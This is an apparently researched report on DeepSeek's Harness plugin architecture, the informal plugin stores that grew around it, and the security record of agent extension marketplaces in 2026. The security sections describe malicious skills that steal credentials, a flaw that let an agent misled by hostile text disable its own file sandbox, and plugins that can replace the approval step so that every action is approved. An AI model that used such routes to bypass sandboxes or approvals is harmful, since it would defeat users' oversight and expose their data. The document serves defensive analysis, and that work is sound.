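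There is less empirical evidence. Koishi has gathered more than 4,000 community plugins over four years, and its users routinely switch plugins off without a restart, which shows that many authors can work with the framework. But Koishi runs on version 3 of Cordis, and the paper describes version 4, which has a new loader. Shi and colleagues did not measure how much Cordis slows a program down or whether it makes developers more productive, and they had no comparison group.

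They collected figures on Visual Studio Code to show the problem they want to solve. Of its 100 most installed extensions in June 2026, 87 contained executable code, and removing any of these requires restarting the process that runs all extensions. Only seven declared a dependency on another extension that did not come with the editor.

Most people probably don't need any of this. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* describes an unsuccessful search for an everyday task in which Cordis has a decisive advantage over Codex. In Codex, a user can switch search services by changing two lines of configuration and restarting, which takes two or three seconds. A part benefits from live replacement only if, between turns, it holds information in memory that isn't in the session log. The component that decides which old messages to compress is one of the few examples.

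The case for Cordis is stronger for an agent that changes its own harness while it works. Such an agent might make many changes a day, and each restart would interrupt its other work. A bad change could also disable the program that the agent needs to repair the damage. Cordis reduces this second risk when it reloads edited code, because it restores the previous module if the new one fails to import.

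### An agent assembled from a configuration file

Harness runs as a tree of plugins, and each row in its configuration names one plugin and its settings. DeepSeek supplies the standard rows in bundles. According to Habr, the base bundle includes model adapters, tools, storage, the sandbox and the approval policy, and another bundle adds the browser interface. A profile is a named selection of bundles, such as "web" for working in a browser or "headless" for running a single task without a browser.

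Harness reads the configuration in four layers, and later layers override earlier ones:

1. the bundles in the profile
2. the user's changes to that profile
3. the user's changes for all profiles on the machine
4. any file given on the command line, like the one that loaded the word counter

A later layer can add a row or change an existing one, but Qiniu warns that Harness replaces all of a row's settings instead of merging them. If a bundle gives a search tool a 30-second time limit and three retries, a user who writes a new row with only a 60-second limit loses the three retries. The --dump-config option prints the configuration that results from all the layers, which makes such mistakes easier to find.

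Harness has six named actions for an existing row, which noze lists as config, disabled, inject, intercept, isolate and group. The Cordis paper explains the less obvious ones. "Isolate" can give a plugin a private copy of a service, so two halves of the program could use different databases under the same name. "Intercept" attaches conditions to the use of a service, so an administrator might let a community plugin read a database but not write to it, without editing the code of either.

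### Swapping the main parts

The model adapter translates between Harness and a model provider's API. Replacing it changes which model Harness uses, while the tools and the history stay the same. A new adapter must follow strict rules about the order of the pieces of a reply. For example, the usage figures must come before the signal that the reply is complete, and nothing may come after that signal.

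According to Habr, permissions have two separate parts: approval determines whether the user must confirm an action, and the sandbox determines which resources the action can reach. The default preset, workspace-write, asks for approval and uses a sandbox, while danger-full-access turns both protections off. A company could leave the sandbox as it is and replace the approval plugin with one that requires a second person to confirm any change to auth.ts, but a replacement plugin could also approve every action.

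The session log is unusually central to Harness. It contains everything the model sees, including system prompts, tool results and text that plugins add. Harness builds the model's history from the log and also uses it to resume a session or branch from an earlier point. A plugin that changed the log could therefore change the history the model receives. Harness adds new entries to the end of the log, but Agentpedia cautions that this does not prove the log is tamper-proof, and asks whether a plugin could alter or delete entries.

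Replacing the agent loop changes how the agent works through a task. A new loop could have one model write the repair to auth.ts and a second model review it before any tests run. In Codex, the loop is part of the compiled program, so replacing it means editing the source and building a new version. In Harness, four lines of a 451-line configuration file specify which package supplies the loop, and a developer can point them at another package. Writing that package is harder, since a full loop can run to hundreds of lines.

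Every part of Harness is a plugin, but DeepSeek doesn't expect people to replace all of them. Its documentation lists 56 services, of which noze counted 26 marked as "seams", or intended extension points, and 29 marked as "core". The model service is a seam, the session log and the tool registry are core, and the agent loop has its own label, "bundle". Developers can replace a core service, since it also comes from a plugin, but many other plugins probably rely on the details of how it behaves.

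### Four run modes, including one that writes plugins

DeepSeek ships four ready-made combinations of plugins, which it calls modes. Standard mode is a full coding agent with file editing, a command line, web search, skills and subagents. Minimal mode has only a command line and a file editor, and is meant for comparing models with as little help from the harness as possible. The command line can still delete files or send them elsewhere, so minimal mode is not a safe mode.

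In Code mode, the model can write a short TypeScript program that calls several tools. For the log-in bug, one program could read auth.ts, run the tests and return only the failures. In Standard mode, each step would normally require another exchange with the model, which would receive the full output every time. Agentpedia notes that the generated program can make it harder to see what the agent is doing, and recommends logging every operation inside it.

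Creator mode has everything in Standard mode, plus tools for inspecting the running program and testing new plugins in memory. A user describes what they want, and the agent writes it as a plugin. The agent can look up available services, write code much like the word counter, load it into the running program and test it. It can also combine plugins into a new mode.

A word counter would be easy for a model to write. According to *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH*, models already routinely write single-purpose tools of a few dozen lines. A complete agent loop is harder because it has to track the task, schedule tools and recover from errors, but the best models can write one if they have accurate information about how Cordis works.

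Cordis protects against only some of the mistakes an agent might make here. It can restore the previous version after an edit with a syntax error, but it wouldn't detect that a word counter loads properly and gives the wrong total. Someone would have to test the counter to find that error.

Creator mode could also change who publishes plugins. Someone who has never written TypeScript could use it to get a working plugin, and might want to share the plugin even though they couldn't judge its code.

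### What this design asks of a store

A Harness plugin can replace the approval step or the agent loop, whereas people browsing a store usually expect an add-on to add something. The plugin's description doesn't have to make the replacement obvious. A useful listing would show which services the plugin provides and which configuration rows it adds, changes or turns off. Most of this information already exists, because authors declare dependencies in the code and configuration changes in a separate file.

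A plugin's declared dependencies don't fully show what it can do. Cordis rejects normal attempts to access an undeclared service through ctx, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code in the same process can bypass this check. Containing such code requires a sandbox outside the language, such as a separate process.

A store would also have to handle plugins that depend on each other, which Cordis matches only by service name. Suppose one plugin connects Harness to a bug tracker and provides a service named "tracker", and a second plugin uses it to fetch the complaint about the log-in bug. If the next version of the first plugin renames the function that fetches complaints, Cordis still finds a service named "tracker" and starts the second plugin, which fails when it calls the old function. Worse, an unrelated author might use the name "tracker" for a service that records working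 hours. A store could reserve service names, as npm does for packages, or put the package's name in front of the service's name. Shi and colleagues discuss the second option but note that it would tie Cordis to an outside registry.

For now, Cordis relies on version ranges. A plugin's author states which versions of another package it works with, and the package manager can catch a mismatch at installation. This works only if authors number their versions in a way that shows which changes break other plugins. Package managers also tend to choose one version of each package, so two plugins that need different versions of the same service may not be able to run together.

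Plugins also depend on the core. Qiniu's sample bundle requires exactly version 0.1.1-rc.2 of the Harness tools package, and DeepSeek says that its core plugins and APIs will continue to change. The developer of even a small word counter would have to test it again whenever DeepSeek changed that package, and a store would need to show users which versions the developer had tested.

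## August to October 2026: how Harness plugins spread without an official store

DeepSeek released Harness without a store where users could check which plugins worked with which version, but people started publishing plugins immediately. Over the next ten weeks, volunteers and then DeepSeek built some of the features a store would have. Most of that work made plugins easier to find and install, and much less went into checking them.

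### A label on GitHub

In Harness's README, DeepSeek asked plugin authors to add the topic "dsh-plugin" to their repositories "for discoverability", according to a copy kept by CodeKK. 量子位's *DeepSeek Harness插件一夜燃爆GitHub* (2026) reported that more than 700 public repositories had the topic by 15 August, two days after the release.

The simplest way to list a plugin is to add the label to its GitHub repository. GitHub shows every repository with the label on one page and also hosts the source code, while many authors publish the installable package on npm. Nobody has to approve the label, so finished plugins appear next to abandoned experiments.

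量子位 described some of the early plugins. dsh-agent-teams let the current agent lead a group, divide up a task and exchange messages with the other agents. dsh-memory-evolve kept facts about a project, such as its deployment port number, from one session to the next. There were also 18 small games to play while the agent worked, and a plugin that filled the screen with adverts in the style of Chinese websites from 2005. Another plugin, deepseek-manners, only added a line after each reply thanking the "Lord Whale", a reference to DeepSeek's logo.

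Volunteers soon made lists that were easier to use. Harness plugins had at least three "awesome lists", which are GitHub pages of hand-picked links on one subject. Others built searchable websites. The makers of one site explained in Product Hunt's *Cordis Plugin* that useful plugins were scattered across GitHub, documentation and community discussions.

Plugins that users found did not always work. In August Atlas Cloud reported that an official compatibility list had 41 integrations marked as compatible and 219 as needing attention. It also cited a tester who could not get any of five third-party tools to work. That is a very small sample, reported secondhand, but such failures were likely while Harness was changing so quickly.

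The plugin checker *upstream radar* lists several ways a healthy-looking Harness plugin repository can lead to a broken installation. For example, the instructions may name a version that the author never published, the plugin may need a newer part of Harness than it declares, or installation may depend on a build tool that the user doesn't have. Users can't see any of these faults on a page of links.

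### dsh-market, a store that volunteers built

The community project dsh-market put a plugin store inside Harness within weeks of the release. Socket's *dshmarket* reproduces the project's README as of 30 August, when the catalogue had more than 2,300 plugins. Users could search by name or category, look at screenshots, sort by popularity and read comments. They could also install, update, disable and remove plugins without using the command line.

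dsh-market gets its catalogue from a separate volunteer project, awesome-dsh-plugin. An author who wants a listing proposes an entry there, and it usually appears in the store within a day of being accepted. An installation then works roughly like this:

1. The user opens the store, which downloads a file named plugins.json from the volunteers' website. The file contains the accepted entries, the npm package that matches each one where there is one, and star counts.
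2. The user picks a plugin and confirms its source. dsh-market rejects any source that is not in the catalogue.
3. dsh-market looks first for an npm package that it can match to the plugin's repository. If there isn't one, it tries a ready-made file from the author's GitHub page, and after that the full source code.
4. The package manager blocks any build scripts, which are programs that run during installation, unless the user allows them for that package.
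5. Harness loads the plugin, usually after the user refreshes the page.

These checks mostly establish where a plugin came from. Blocking build scripts stops hostile code from running during installation, but the plugin's own code runs as soon as Harness loads it. dsh-market's developers call the catalogue curated and warn that a listing is not an endorsement, but their README does not explain what the volunteers look for in a new entry. If the catalogue started when Harness came out, it grew by about 135 plugins a day, and volunteers probably could not have read that much code closely.

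The catalogue file is also a single point of failure. dsh-market downloads it each time the store opens, so a correction or removal takes effect quickly, but so would a malicious entry if someone gained control of the file. Users who cannot reach the website can switch to a mirror, but then have to trust whoever runs it.

dsh-market has more tools for plugins that conflict. One page shows the order in which plugins load and points out duplicates and mismatched versions. If something is broken, the user can copy a ready-made repair request and give it to an agent. The request tells the agent to check first whether it is running inside the installation that it is about to repair. If so, the agent must leave the running program alone and write two scripts, one to make the repair and one to reverse it, for the user to run from outside.

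Of a store's four jobs, dsh-market did listing well and left hosting to npm and GitHub. It didn't review plugins thoroughly, but its comment threads let users warn each other about bad ones. It had no system for paying authors, though sorting by stars gave popular authors some publicity.

### Version 0.2 and the September roadmap

On 29 September DeepSeek released a preview of Harness 0.2 with desktop apps for macOS and Windows. People could now use Harness without setting up a programming environment, so plugins could reach many more users who had never installed a package from a command line.

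The new version had its own plugin page, where users could install a package by its npm name, read its description, see its source, and disable or uninstall it, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness v0.2预览版发布* (2026). Seeing the source helps users who already know which authors to trust. The page made installation easier but did not list third-party plugins, so users still had to learn a package's name elsewhere.

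Plugins that users made in Creator mode appeared on the same page. In an example on DeepSeek's product page, a user asks for a floating Pomodoro timer, which divides work into short sessions with breaks. The agent looked up where in the interface such a window could go, wrote a 638-line file and a short package description, and installed and tested the plugin, all in under five and a half minutes. This is DeepSeek's own demonstration, so it probably shows the feature at its best, but it suggests that some users will make small plugins for themselves and never publish them.

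On 30 September, 智东西 reported that DeepSeek planned to "build an official plugin marketplace" (建设官方插件市场) as part of its work on later versions. DeepSeek also said it would gradually stabilise the plugin API, make fewer changes that break existing plugins, and reduce the work of adapting a plugin to each new version. It planned to improve the sandbox and security as well. In October, 智东西 reported a fuller statement in which the Harness team said it would make third-party plugins easier to find, obtain and manage.

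These promises addressed the complaints that plugin authors and users had made since August. As reported, the promises did not include an opening date for the store or a plan for reviewing plugins.

### Running Claude Code mods in Harness

On 3 October, two days after Anthropic released mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside Claude Code, DeepSeek added an experimental compatibility layer for them. It appeared in Harness version 0.2.1-alpha.1. The layer connects code written for Anthropic's interface to Harness's own plugin system. 机器之心's *太卷了！DeepSeek假期更新* (2026) describes three mods that DeepSeek had working examples of:

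- Token Weather shows how full the model's context window is as a weather forecast, with storms when space is running out.
- Blast Radius shows what a risky command would affect and lets the user decide whether to run it.
- Replay Theater lets the user step back through the agent's changes to files.

Together they cover a display, a check before an action, and a record of past work. For Blast Radius, the layer has to notify the mod before Harness runs a command, show the mod's warning, and act on the user's answer.

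Four of Claude Code's built-in mods did not run in Harness because DeepSeek had not yet connected some of the events and interface features they needed. These mods show changes to files, read AGENTS.md, send usage data, and enforce an organisation's security rules. The lack of the security mod, sec-default, matters most for safety, because a company that relies on it in Claude Code would have to enforce the same rules another way in Harness.

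Users also could not copy a Claude Code plugin straight into Harness, because each mod had to be adapted to the way Harness loads plugins. The layer therefore added very little to the supply of Harness plugins in October. Sessions, memory and skills were simpler to bring across, and in August a community plugin, dsh-claude-move, could already import them from Claude Code.

According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek Harness国庆假期上新！90后负责人回应* (2026), Cui Tianyi said the main purpose was to test whether the abilities that mods give plugin authors are roughly a subset of what Harness plugins can already do. Cui added that running every mod smoothly might be technically possible later, if the team thought it worth the effort.

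The three examples modestly support Cui's idea, since they show that Harness can reproduce several quite different abilities. The four that failed don't refute it, because the missing connections may only need more work. A better test would be to run mods chosen by people outside DeepSeek.

Some people in China took the layer as a sign that DeepSeek was copying Anthropic. Cui replied on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that the team had settled on "everything is a plugin" before it wrote any code. People could already use DeepSeek's models in Claude Code and Codex, according to APPSO's *DeepSeek回应“抄作业* (2026), and Cui asked what another similar product would add.

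### The Discover tab

By 21 October DeepSeek had added the experimental "Discover" tab, which showed third-party indexes on Harness's plugin page. 智东西 reported that dsh-market supplied a compatible index, so people could see its catalogue without installing dsh-market.

The arrangement resembles Claude Code's marketplaces, except that Harness had no official index to start from. DeepSeek provided the place where listings appear, and whoever ran each index decided what the listings contained.

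Public descriptions of the feature don't specify the format of a Discover index. Judging by dsh-market's own plugins.json, the file probably has to describe each plugin and link it to a package or repository that Harness can download. As with Claude Code's marketplaces, the index's owner may have no control over later changes to a plugin's code unless its version is pinned.

It is also unclear what Harness checks when someone installs from the tab. 智东西 did not describe any code inspection, and it advised readers to check a plugin's source because a community listing does not officially certify quality. dsh-market's block on build scripts and its approved-source rule are part of its own installer, so they may not apply to plugins installed through Discover.

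Users could add several indexes at once. 快科技's *DeepSeek Harness插件系统被吐槽* (2026) reported in November that the indexes had made plugins easier to find and update, but that upgrading Harness could still break plugins or stop the program from starting. An index could only offer the versions that a plugin's author had released, so fixing a broken plugin still depended on the author.

Volunteers had started doing some reviewing separately. In *dshpkg*, the developer Exaggarate offers a scanner that grades each plugin. Exaggarate advises users not to load a plugin graded D, and to treat an A as meaning only that nothing is obviously wrong. A plugin can also get a low grade for intended behavior, such as an updater starting other programs, so a person still has to read the code the scanner flags.

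HOL Registry's *best deepseek plugins* page lists Harness plugins with trust scores, so the empty catalogue on the registry's other page was probably a loading problem. It too tells users to review the package and its permissions before installing. These services help people who look for them, but someone who clicks "install" in Discover may never see a grade.

### What people built

Many popular plugins added features that Harness lacked. DSH Better Sidebar, for example, puts files, a code editor, a terminal and version control next to the conversation. A user fixing the log-in bug could inspect the agent's change to auth.ts and run the tests without opening another program. Other developers can add their own pages and file viewers to the sidebar. Each release works only with certain versions of Harness, so users have to choose one that matches their version.

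The plugin dsh-context shows what is using up the model's context window. It shows the system prompt and tool results separately, and how each grows during a task. If an agent's answers get worse after an hour, the user can check whether Harness has compressed earlier conversation. The plugin also estimates costs and keeps statistics across sessions.

ModLens is for models that can't process images. It sends a screenshot to an outside vision service and gives the model a structured description of the text, layout and contents. The user has to set up that service and may have to pay for it. Screenshots may contain private information, so it also matters which company receives them.

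dsh-browser lets an agent open web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It combines a Harness plugin with a Chrome extension and reads the structure of a page, so the model doesn't need a screenshot at every step. The agent may be able to act on sites where the user is already logged in, which is useful but risky. 智东西 advised users to be careful about the permissions they give it.

A store would tell users more with a separate label for each ability than with one general warning for all four plugins. dsh-context mainly needs access to the session, whereas ModLens sends data to another company and dsh-browser can take actions on other people's websites.

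### Why stars and repository counts do not measure use

智东西 chose its 12 recommended projects partly by their GitHub stars. OpenDesign had the most, with about 102,800, while DSH Better Sidebar had about 4,400 and dsh-context about 2,700. But OpenDesign is a separate design program that works with several agents, so many of the people who starred it may never have opened Harness.

Repository counts are a poor measure of how much plugins are used. They include plugins that don't install, jokes and projects abandoned after a day, and they leave out private plugins, even those a whole company uses every day. According to APPSO, developers had built "AI workbenches" for particular industries from Harness plugins that they usually did not publish, and DeepSeek supported this.

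The totals are also hard to compare over time. The 700 repositories in mid-August were labelled by their authors, while the 2,300 plugins at the end of the month were listed in a volunteer catalogue. DeepSeek may have used a third method for its November figure of about 35,000. The number of plugins almost certainly grew a great deal, but these figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

Downloads reflect use somewhat more closely, but they can overstate how many people chose to install a plugin. Socket listed about 128,000 weekly downloads and 106 published versions for dsh-market. If its first version came out with Harness, it averaged about six new versions a day, and a user who installed every update would account for dozens of downloads a week. At least one unofficial desktop app also included dsh-market by default, so some people got it without choosing it.

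Amplifying's *deepseek harness* (2026) recorded 277,376 stars and 826,548 weekly npm downloads for Harness itself in early November. The download figure excludes installs by other methods and copies from mirrors and caches. It can also count one person many times, because automated test systems often download the same package again for each test.

A better measure would be how many people ran a particular plugin on a given day. dsh-market can't provide that number because it sends no usage data to its developers. DeepSeek's statistic, that about 60 percent of users had third-party plugins, is closer to actual use, but it doesn't show which plugins they had or whether they kept them.

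## Malicious and faulty extensions in open agent stores during 2026

Harness is too new to have much of a safety record, and download counts don't show whether a plugin is safe. DeepSeek has promised better plugin security along with its store, and older stores give some idea of what that security would involve. In the best-documented case, attackers published hundreds of harmful listings on ClawHub within about a week in early 2026.

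### ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that many people use as a personal assistant, and ClawHub is its public store for skills. SC Media reported that Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Yomtov found that 341 of them (12 percent) were malicious. All but six of the malicious skills seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc and disclosed on 1 February.

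*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the campaign worked. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones, then inflated the download counts and ratings so that the fakes ranked above the originals. People who installed a fake got software that stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data from Macs and Windows machines. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. Nobody checked who the publishers were, so the attackers' accounts looked like any other new account.

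According to a timeline from the security vendor Secure Blink, the first 14 or so malicious skills appeared between 27 and 29 January, and by 1 February there were more than 230 across ClawHub and GitHub.

Other companies got different totals. By 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Antiy's total equals 41 percent of the number of skills Koi examined, so it probably includes skills that ClawHub had already removed or that appeared after Koi's audit. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's figure of about 17 percent, which is based on skills from the platform's first few weeks. These figures all count listings and don't show how many people installed the skills, and neither do the faked download numbers.

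OpenClaw's creator responded within days by letting users report suspicious skills. ClawHub also began working with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). By March, ClawHub had a scanner that combined VirusTotal's signatures with a language model that read the code, as *SkillProbe* (2026) describes. The scanner ran after publication, so a harmful skill could still reach some users before the scan finished.

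ClawHub now shows users security verdicts. The verdict for a plugin that connects OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models is "benign", though OpenClaw says this does not guarantee the plugin is free of risk.

### Malicious skills and vulnerable ones

A malicious skill is written to cause harm, while a vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone else could exploit or that exposes data by accident. For example, the debugging routine for the log-in bug would be vulnerable if it told the model to print the database password to test the connection, even though the team that wrote it only wanted to fix the bug. Published figures for "dangerous" skills range from a fraction of one percent to nearly half, partly because some include only malicious skills and others include both kinds.

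*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a large study of vulnerabilities, examined skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English skills, and skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, which left 31,132. About 26 percent had at least one of 14 kinds of weakness, and skills that included scripts were about twice as likely as others to have one.

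The researchers also had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and they note that malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear this way. The language filter matters for Harness because many of its plugins come from Chinese developers.

The security company Snyk checked 3,984 skills for one weakness and found that 283 of them, or 7.1 percent, exposed passwords or access keys in the model's context window. This fault is serious, but it is usually a mistake by the skill's author.

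A follow-up study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), found a much lower rate of confirmed malicious skills. The researchers started with 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 were malicious, about one in 630. Some stole data, and others took control of what the agent did. A single actor who imitated well-known brands was behind 54 percent of the activity. Confirming malice from behaviour keeps false alarms low but would miss a skill that behaves well during testing, so 157 is best read as a minimum. Koi's figure of 12 percent was higher largely because Koi audited one store during an attack.

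The stores' own scanners flag a much larger share of skills than the follow-up study confirmed as malicious. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners marked 46.8 percent of skills as suspicious at ClawHub, 23 percent at Skills.sh and 6 percent at SkillsDirectory. The stores don't carry the same skills, but the gap is so large that the scanners probably differ too. If 12 percent of ClawHub's skills were still malicious and its scanner caught every one, about three-quarters of the skills it flagged would not be malicious. Some of those skills may have had real weaknesses, but users who see a warning on nearly half of all skills will probably start to ignore the warnings.

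Researchers also disagree about what a scanner should examine. The detector in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reads only the text of each SKILL.md file, and the people who checked its results also worked from the text. This approach is safe and can cover a whole store, but it doesn't reveal what an accompanying script does. *MalSkillBench* (2026) uses malicious skills that were verified by running them, and notes that most research so far has focused on harmful instructions, with much less on harmful code. Harness plugins consist mainly of code, so harmful code is the more relevant problem for DeepSeek.

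### Cases closer to Harness

The clearest evidence for Claude Code is a demonstration reported by Red Hat (2026), in which researchers at the security company PromptArmor publicly worked through a complete attack using a malicious plugin. Red Hat is more broadly concerned that once a user agrees to one installation, a skill can call a command, the command can run a script, and the script can contact an MCP server, all without separate consent. It also warns that plugin updates have no version pinning or content check, though this applies only to catalogue entries that don't specify an exact version.

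There is no comparable public case for Codex plugins, but harmful MCP servers do exist. *MAL-2026-4206*, an entry in OSV's public database of faulty and malicious packages, describes one on npm that was advertised as a code auditing tool for blockchain developers. It had no real auditing function and gathered information about the login keys on its users' machines.

Harness had no publicly confirmed attack through a third-party plugin by early December 2026, but no published study had scanned for malicious Harness plugins on the scale of the skill studies. The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that the plugins are safe. Harness had been out for less than four months, and ClawHub's malicious skills were found because somebody checked every listing.

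On 6 August, a week before the Harness release, OSV's *MAL-2026-13420* (2026) flagged an npm package with "deepseek" in its name that sent out information about the user's computer during installation. The package can't have been built as a Harness plugin, because Harness wasn't yet public, but it shows that DeepSeek's name was already on untrustworthy packages.

The other incident involves one of DeepSeek's own plugins. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Harness Blamed for $1M Crypto Theft After Uploading Session Logs*, reported that a cryptocurrency user blamed the loss of nearly $1 million on a plugin that is on by default and sends session logs to DeepSeek. The user had kept a wallet's private key in a file that Harness processed. Nobody has proved a connection, and DeepSeek had not commented. Even if the key was in an uploaded log, that wouldn't explain how a thief got it. But the complaint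 suggests that users need clear descriptions of the plugins that come with Harness as well as the ones they add.

Faulty plugins are much better documented. In *DeepSeek Harness 的插件体验短板* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 雷锋网 analysed 1,883 rejections published by someone who had screened the repositories labelled as Harness plugins. In 93 percent of cases, the project was rejected because Harness could not install it. Reporters then randomly sampled 50 rejected projects and found only one that was practically empty. Most of the rest contained real code, including five Windows launchers, but the code was badly packaged or unrelated to plugins.

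Some plugins also stopped working. Exaggarate cites a community tracker listing 12 popular plugins that failed to install or start on recent versions of Harness. Exaggarate offers a tool for checking plugins, so it has some stake in the problem, but the failures match what other users reported.

### What an installed Harness plugin can reach

A Harness plugin runs inside the main Harness process, so it has whatever access the user's account gives that process. Harness has three permission levels for files (read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access), but they did not limit a small test plugin written by 雷锋网. The plugin tried nine actions at each level, and all nine succeeded every time. Under read-only, it listed the files in the folder where login keys are usually kept, read the user's API key, wrote a temporary file and connected to the internet.

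The levels failed to stop the plugin because they apply only to the model's requests, whereas a plugin's code is already running and needs no approval. 雷锋网 collected its data by 25 August, before the desktop version, and DeepSeek has since said it will improve the sandbox. Stopping such a plugin would probably require running it in a separate process, which would remove some of the direct access that makes Harness plugins powerful.

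The sandbox only partly restricts even the model. By default, an August version limited writes to the project and temporary folders, but "reads and network access are not confined", according to documentation quoted in The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026). An agent could therefore read a file elsewhere on the computer and send it over the network without breaking a sandbox rule. On 27 August, DeepSeek fixed a flaw that let an agent misled by hostile text turn off the sandbox.

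A plugin can replace Harness's protections altogether. NodeOps makes one that runs the agent's work in a remote sandbox. According to its documentation, installing it disables Harness's own sandbox and permission presets and uses the company's service instead. This documented change may well make the user safer, but a hostile plugin could replace the same parts with ones that allow everything, and the user might notice only that Harness had stopped asking for approval. People already let outside code make some of these decisions. Socket's *dsh-auto-review-plugin* page describes a plugin that reviews the agent's actions and lets the user override the result.

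Huxiu's *DeepSeek Harness 发布后，Agent 这门生意变了* (2026) gives an example of why such replacements are useful. An insurance company that cannot send customer records to an outside sandbox could use Harness to substitute one on its own servers and keep the rest of the agent. Huxiu also warns that a flaw in any one plugin could bring down the whole agent, and expects a mature system to need security reviews and compatibility tests.

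A remote sandbox protects the user's computer from the agent's commands, but it may not protect the user from other plugins. The cloud company Blaxel has a plugin that moves commands and file operations to its servers, while credentials, conversations and model requests stay on the user's computer. A malicious plugin in the same Harness process could still try to read them.

Plugins that replace the model connection need particular attention because everything the model reads passes through them. 雷锋网 found 69 of these, several of which used people's existing subscriptions to other companies' models, but only two plugins that replaced the agent loop. A store could very closely examine the few plugins that replace the loop, the sandbox or the approval step, and then review the model connectors.

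Some authors reduce the risk by including no code in their plugins. Rotifer's plugin contains only skills and two configuration entries. One entry points Harness's built-in skill loader to the skills, and the other starts an MCP server through Harness's own bridge. This leaves a reviewer much less to read inside the main process, but the reviewer would also have to check the MCP server, which is a Rotifer program that runs on the user's computer.

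DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* recommends running Harness in a virtual machine or container with few privileges, and installing only plugins, skills, hooks and MCP servers that come from trusted sources and "have been reviewed". Someone who has just downloaded the desktop app is unlikely to set up a virtual machine first, and the policy doesn't name anyone who reviews plugins.

### How well a store's defences work

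The simplest defence is to verify publishers' identities. This would have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out, since twelve accounts were enough to publish over a thousand skills. Identity checks do little against a stolen account, however. Microsoft (2026) reported in May that an attacker had taken over the account of a maintainer of @antv, a family of data-visualisation packages on npm, and published malicious versions. The attack also affected a package that depended on them and had more than a million weekly downloads. Harness plugins on npm face the same risk.

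A publisher's track record is of limited use in judging an extension. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) covers 6,309 moderately popular skills on ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. They came from 2,392 publishers, and the typical publisher had one skill in the sample. A store can verify such a publisher's identity, but it has hardly any earlier work to judge them by.

Automated scanning is the only check that can easily cover every version of every plugin. It is good at finding known malware and passwords left in code, but worse at judging intent, as the stores' very different warning rates suggest. ClawHub's scanner also examined each skill separately, so it could miss two skills that were dangerous only in combination. This risk would be greater for a Harness store than for most, because Harness plugins call one another directly.

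A human reviewer can ask whether a plugin's behaviour makes sense for its stated purpose. A sidebar that reads project files is normal, but a colour theme that does so needs an explanation. At half an hour per plugin, however, ten full-time reviewers would need about a year to read the roughly 35,000 plugins that DeepSeek counted in November. Anthropic reviews only new listings by hand, which takes less time but leaves updates to the scanner. It would make sense for DeepSeek to review a plugin again whenever an update changes which parts of Harness it replaces.

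Signing lets users check that a package came from a particular publisher or build system and that nobody has altered it since. In August, 雷锋网 found no signing or verification for Harness plugins in DeepSeek's repository and documentation. Signing would help users detect a file that someone had changed on a mirror site, but it can't show that the original was harmless. Trend Micro describes an attack in which someone got a project's own release system to build and sign a malicious npm package. Socket reported ten malicious versions of another npm package, all with valid provenance, the record that links a package to its source and build.

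Pinning to an exact version would have protected @antv users who stayed on an older one. It doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and it delays security fixes. A store could reduce that delay by holding each update only briefly while it runs checks, and by releasing urgent security fixes sooner.

Declared permissions would tell users what a plugin needs before they install it. ZeroClaw Labs, which makes a different agent, has plugin authors list permissions such as making web requests or reading environment variables. The plugins are in WebAssembly, a format that can run isolated from the rest of a program, so the agent can enforce the list. The documentation marks file permissions as not yet implemented. In Harness, a permission list would help reviewers and honest authors, but a malicious plugin in the main process could ignore it.

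The last defence is to remove a plugin once someone discovers it is harmful. Marketplaces can do this reliably when they know about the problem, and they took down all 157 malicious skills that the researchers reported. Finding harmful plugins is harder, and users need somewhere to report them. DeepSeek's policy gives an email address for security vulnerabilities, but 雷锋网 had found no security reporting channel in August.

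Harness could block copies that people have already installed by downloading a list of banned plugins each time it starts and refusing to load any plugin on it. This would work even for people who never visit the store again. However, a malicious plugin that had already run might have disabled the check or installed something outside Harness. In its entry on the fake auditing tool, OSV advises people to treat the computer as fully compromised and change every password and key from a different machine, because deleting the package may leave other malicious software behind. A store would therefore have to warn everyone who had installed the plugin, including those who had since removed it.

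## November 2026: what DeepSeek announced and what it left undecided

The Harness team announced DeepSeek's planned plugin store in a post on the evening of 5 November, together with usage figures and a plan to support plugin authors. According to *六成用户自己造插件* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report, DeepSeek repeated the news on X on 8 November. DeepSeek has not said who will look for harmful plugins or whether the store will warn people who installed one.

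### What DeepSeek promised

According to 杨, who gives the closest account of DeepSeek's wording, DeepSeek said it would make the plugin API more stable and compatible, improve plugin security, and build an official store so that authors could upload plugins more easily and users could find the ones they need.

"Upload" leaves open who would host the plugins. DeepSeek might host the files itself, or it might only ask plugin authors for the name of an npm package. DeepSeek could immediately stop serving a harmful version if it hosted the files, but if it only listed npm packages, it could delete the listing and would need npm to remove the package.

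DeepSeek again promised a more stable API, as it had in the September roadmap. It did not say which version would be the first with a stable API, or how much notice plugin authors would get before a breaking change. An author deciding whether to spend a month on a plugin would probably want to know both.

In August, noze found no documented registry or list of approved plugins, and the reports of DeepSeek's November post don't name any specific security measure that the company would add.

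智东西 reported that version 0.2.2-alpha.3, a test release from 3 November, two days before the post, turned off two checks on file changes by default. One checked whether the agent had read a file before changing it, and the other protected changes made outside Harness. The sandbox and the review screen stayed. The two checks mainly prevent accidents, so turning them off does not contradict a promise about plugin security, but users now have to know about them to turn them on.

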